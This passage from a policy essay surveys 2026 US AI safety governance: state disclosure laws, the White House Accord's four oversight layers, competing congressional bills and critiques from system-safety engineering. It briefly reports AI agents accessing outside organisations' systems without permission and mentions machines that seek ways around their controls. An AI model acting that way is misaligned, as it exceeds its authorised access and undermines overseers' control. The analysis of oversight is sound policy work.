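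The enacted state laws therefore require less than the engineering form of the public-safety argument would. A company must say how it manages catastrophic risk, but it need not show that its model is safe. Disclosure has supporters that SB 1047 never had. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. How much disclosure achieves will depend on the officials who apply the laws. Ziosi and twelve co-authors, including Cuéllar, argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

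In November 2026, California published recommendations for safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Governor Newsom, who had vetoed a bill with some of these features two years earlier, presented the recommendations as a way to fill a gap left by the federal government.

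### Voluntary promises and informal control

The Trump administration opposed binding limits on AI but still intervened in how companies released their models. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and let officials approve customers one by one, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). By July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). This control may have protected the public more than SB 53 does, since the government could delay a release. But no statute set the criteria, so companies and citizens could not easily tell whether officials were applying them fairly.

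In the same year, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) accessed outside organisations' computer systems without permission, and several leading companies had to admit that the agents were theirs. After these incidents, the public-safety argument no longer depended on what a future machine might do. Employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and the phrase came to mean controlling how fast the most capable systems improve.

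Trump responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that he signed with executives of six companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. Controls within the company monitor models during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes faults.
3. An outside auditor checks them independently.
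4. A committee of independent board members reviews the audits and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Engineers would recognise this arrangement, in which each layer may catch what the previous one missed. The government's part in it is very small. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), he described the approach as self-policing while demands for regulation were growing.

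The administration's language soon became firmer. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the force told AI companies to report incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes Clayton saying that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and reports that the force was considering making incident reports mandatory. On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives as 31 December for hiring outside auditors and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards and a first board review.

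### The bills before Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The figure is weak evidence of how many voted out of fear of losing control of AI, because the question also covered data centres, which many people dislike for their use of power and water. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres.

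Several proposals for AI safety legislation were competing by December. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced what became the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared it with two other bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), written for Transformer. Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

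| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
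| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department can ask a federal judge to halt a model |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to writing the engineering form into law, because models would have to meet safety standards before a company used them, even internally. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to keep overseeing the research. In 2014 Russell had told sceptics that nobody in the field wanted to regulate basic research, but by 2026 members of both parties were drafting something close to such regulation. Hashim and colleagues favour the bill but note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

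Any such bill also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an appeal for legislation, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. Even if all of them voted for a bill, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. He thinks a strong bill on its own is unlikely to get that many votes, but that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports might. States have already adopted these measures.

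### Does AI safety use the methods of safety engineering?

Some of the strongest criticism of this policy came from safety professionals. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had prepared for an intergovernmental summit in Paris. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a discipline that has dealt with dangerous software for decades. Its practitioners identify, eliminate and control hazards, and they treat managers, operators, laws and public opinion as parts of the system along with the machine.

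Dobbe argues that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability. Suppose the care robot always delivers exactly the drugs listed in the patient's record. If the home updates its records once a week and has one nurse on duty at night, the robot may give a patient a drug that her doctor stopped on Monday, and nobody may notice. The patient is then harmed even though every part worked as specified. Daily updates or a second nurse might prevent this, but a better AI model would not, and the company that trained the model knows nothing about the home's record updates or staffing.

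From this he concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because safety has to be designed into a particular system for a particular use and a general-purpose model has no particular use. He cites the International AI Safety Report in support. It acknowledges that existing methods offer no guarantees or numerical estimates of risk like those in other safety-critical industries. The report recommends a system-safety approach in its body, but he complains that the summary policymakers read leaves it out.

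His criticism applies better to the research than to the new laws. Whistleblower protection, incident reports and audits all concern how an organisation behaves, and system-safety engineers have long wanted them. But the state laws cover only the developer, not the nurse or the weekly records. Taken strictly, his conclusion would also forbid most of the AI products people use, unless each hospital or bank did its own hazard analysis. Friendly AI researchers could add that his discipline developed around machines that do not look for ways around their controls. Better management also helps with machines that do, but somebody still has to work out what those machines will try to do.

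### Which harms belong to AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini take up the dispute over scope that Harris had raised in her London speech. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. Many safety researchers would accept this definition if shown it. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, the same researchers wrongly treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal, and wrongly speak as if the field were about future catastrophes or were a branch of safety engineering.

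People care about how "AI safety" is defined because the definition affects who gets research money and whom politicians treat as an expert. If a minister invites "AI safety researchers" to give advice, the narrow definition includes specialists on loss of control but leaves out people who study discriminatory hiring software. Under the broad definition, each proposal would compete on how much harm it might prevent.

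One difficulty is that the broad definition covers a very large number of subjects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include economic harm and the theft of artists' work, which call for different skills from proving that a machine will accept correction. A law also needs a shorter list of harms than a research field does, because companies must know what to report. Biden's executive order used a broad idea of safety, and Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office. Britain's narrower institute kept its budget and testers. These two cases can't show that breadth was the reason, since the governments had different politics, but they help explain why officials who wanted the work to continue might accept a narrower name.

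### Whom the alarm serves

Sceptics have also argued that fear of AI helps the companies that sell it. Ng said in 2023 that some large technology firms were spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors. In 2026, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep competitors out. He was investigating several of them at the time for possible harm to consumers.

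The evidence is mixed on whether large AI companies wanted regulation to protect them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if they did. Anthropic's draft bill would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, so a small competitor would avoid the costs of complying. Other parts of the draft suit a large company better. It would override some state laws, whereas the three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. It would also let government stop a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. None of the incidents that leading companies had disclosed by November 2026 had come near that level.

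A danger can be real even when a company benefits from the rule against it. Expensive drug trials, for example, protect patients even though they also help drug companies by keeping competitors out. The objection that companies benefit is a good reason to examine who wrote each clause, but not to reject every clause.

### Laws are not findings

Political acceptance of AI safety grew much faster than scientific agreement about the dangers. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly. AI researchers also want more safety research, but relatively few name extinction or loss of control as their main worry. The International AI Safety Report, the most official attempt to say what scientists know, recorded broad disagreement about how fast AI will improve and how serious its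 risks are. Legislators can vote for incident reporting without taking a side in this disagreement, because the reports are useful whether or not the worst forecasts are right.

Public bodies could help to settle such disagreements by publishing what they find. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. The American AI centre had published some evaluations of AI systems but then stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress asked why. It still issued guidance, and NIST announced a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing, but other scientists need test results to check whether the guidance works. The accord's auditors may not supply these, since their reports go to a committee of the company's board and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish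 them.
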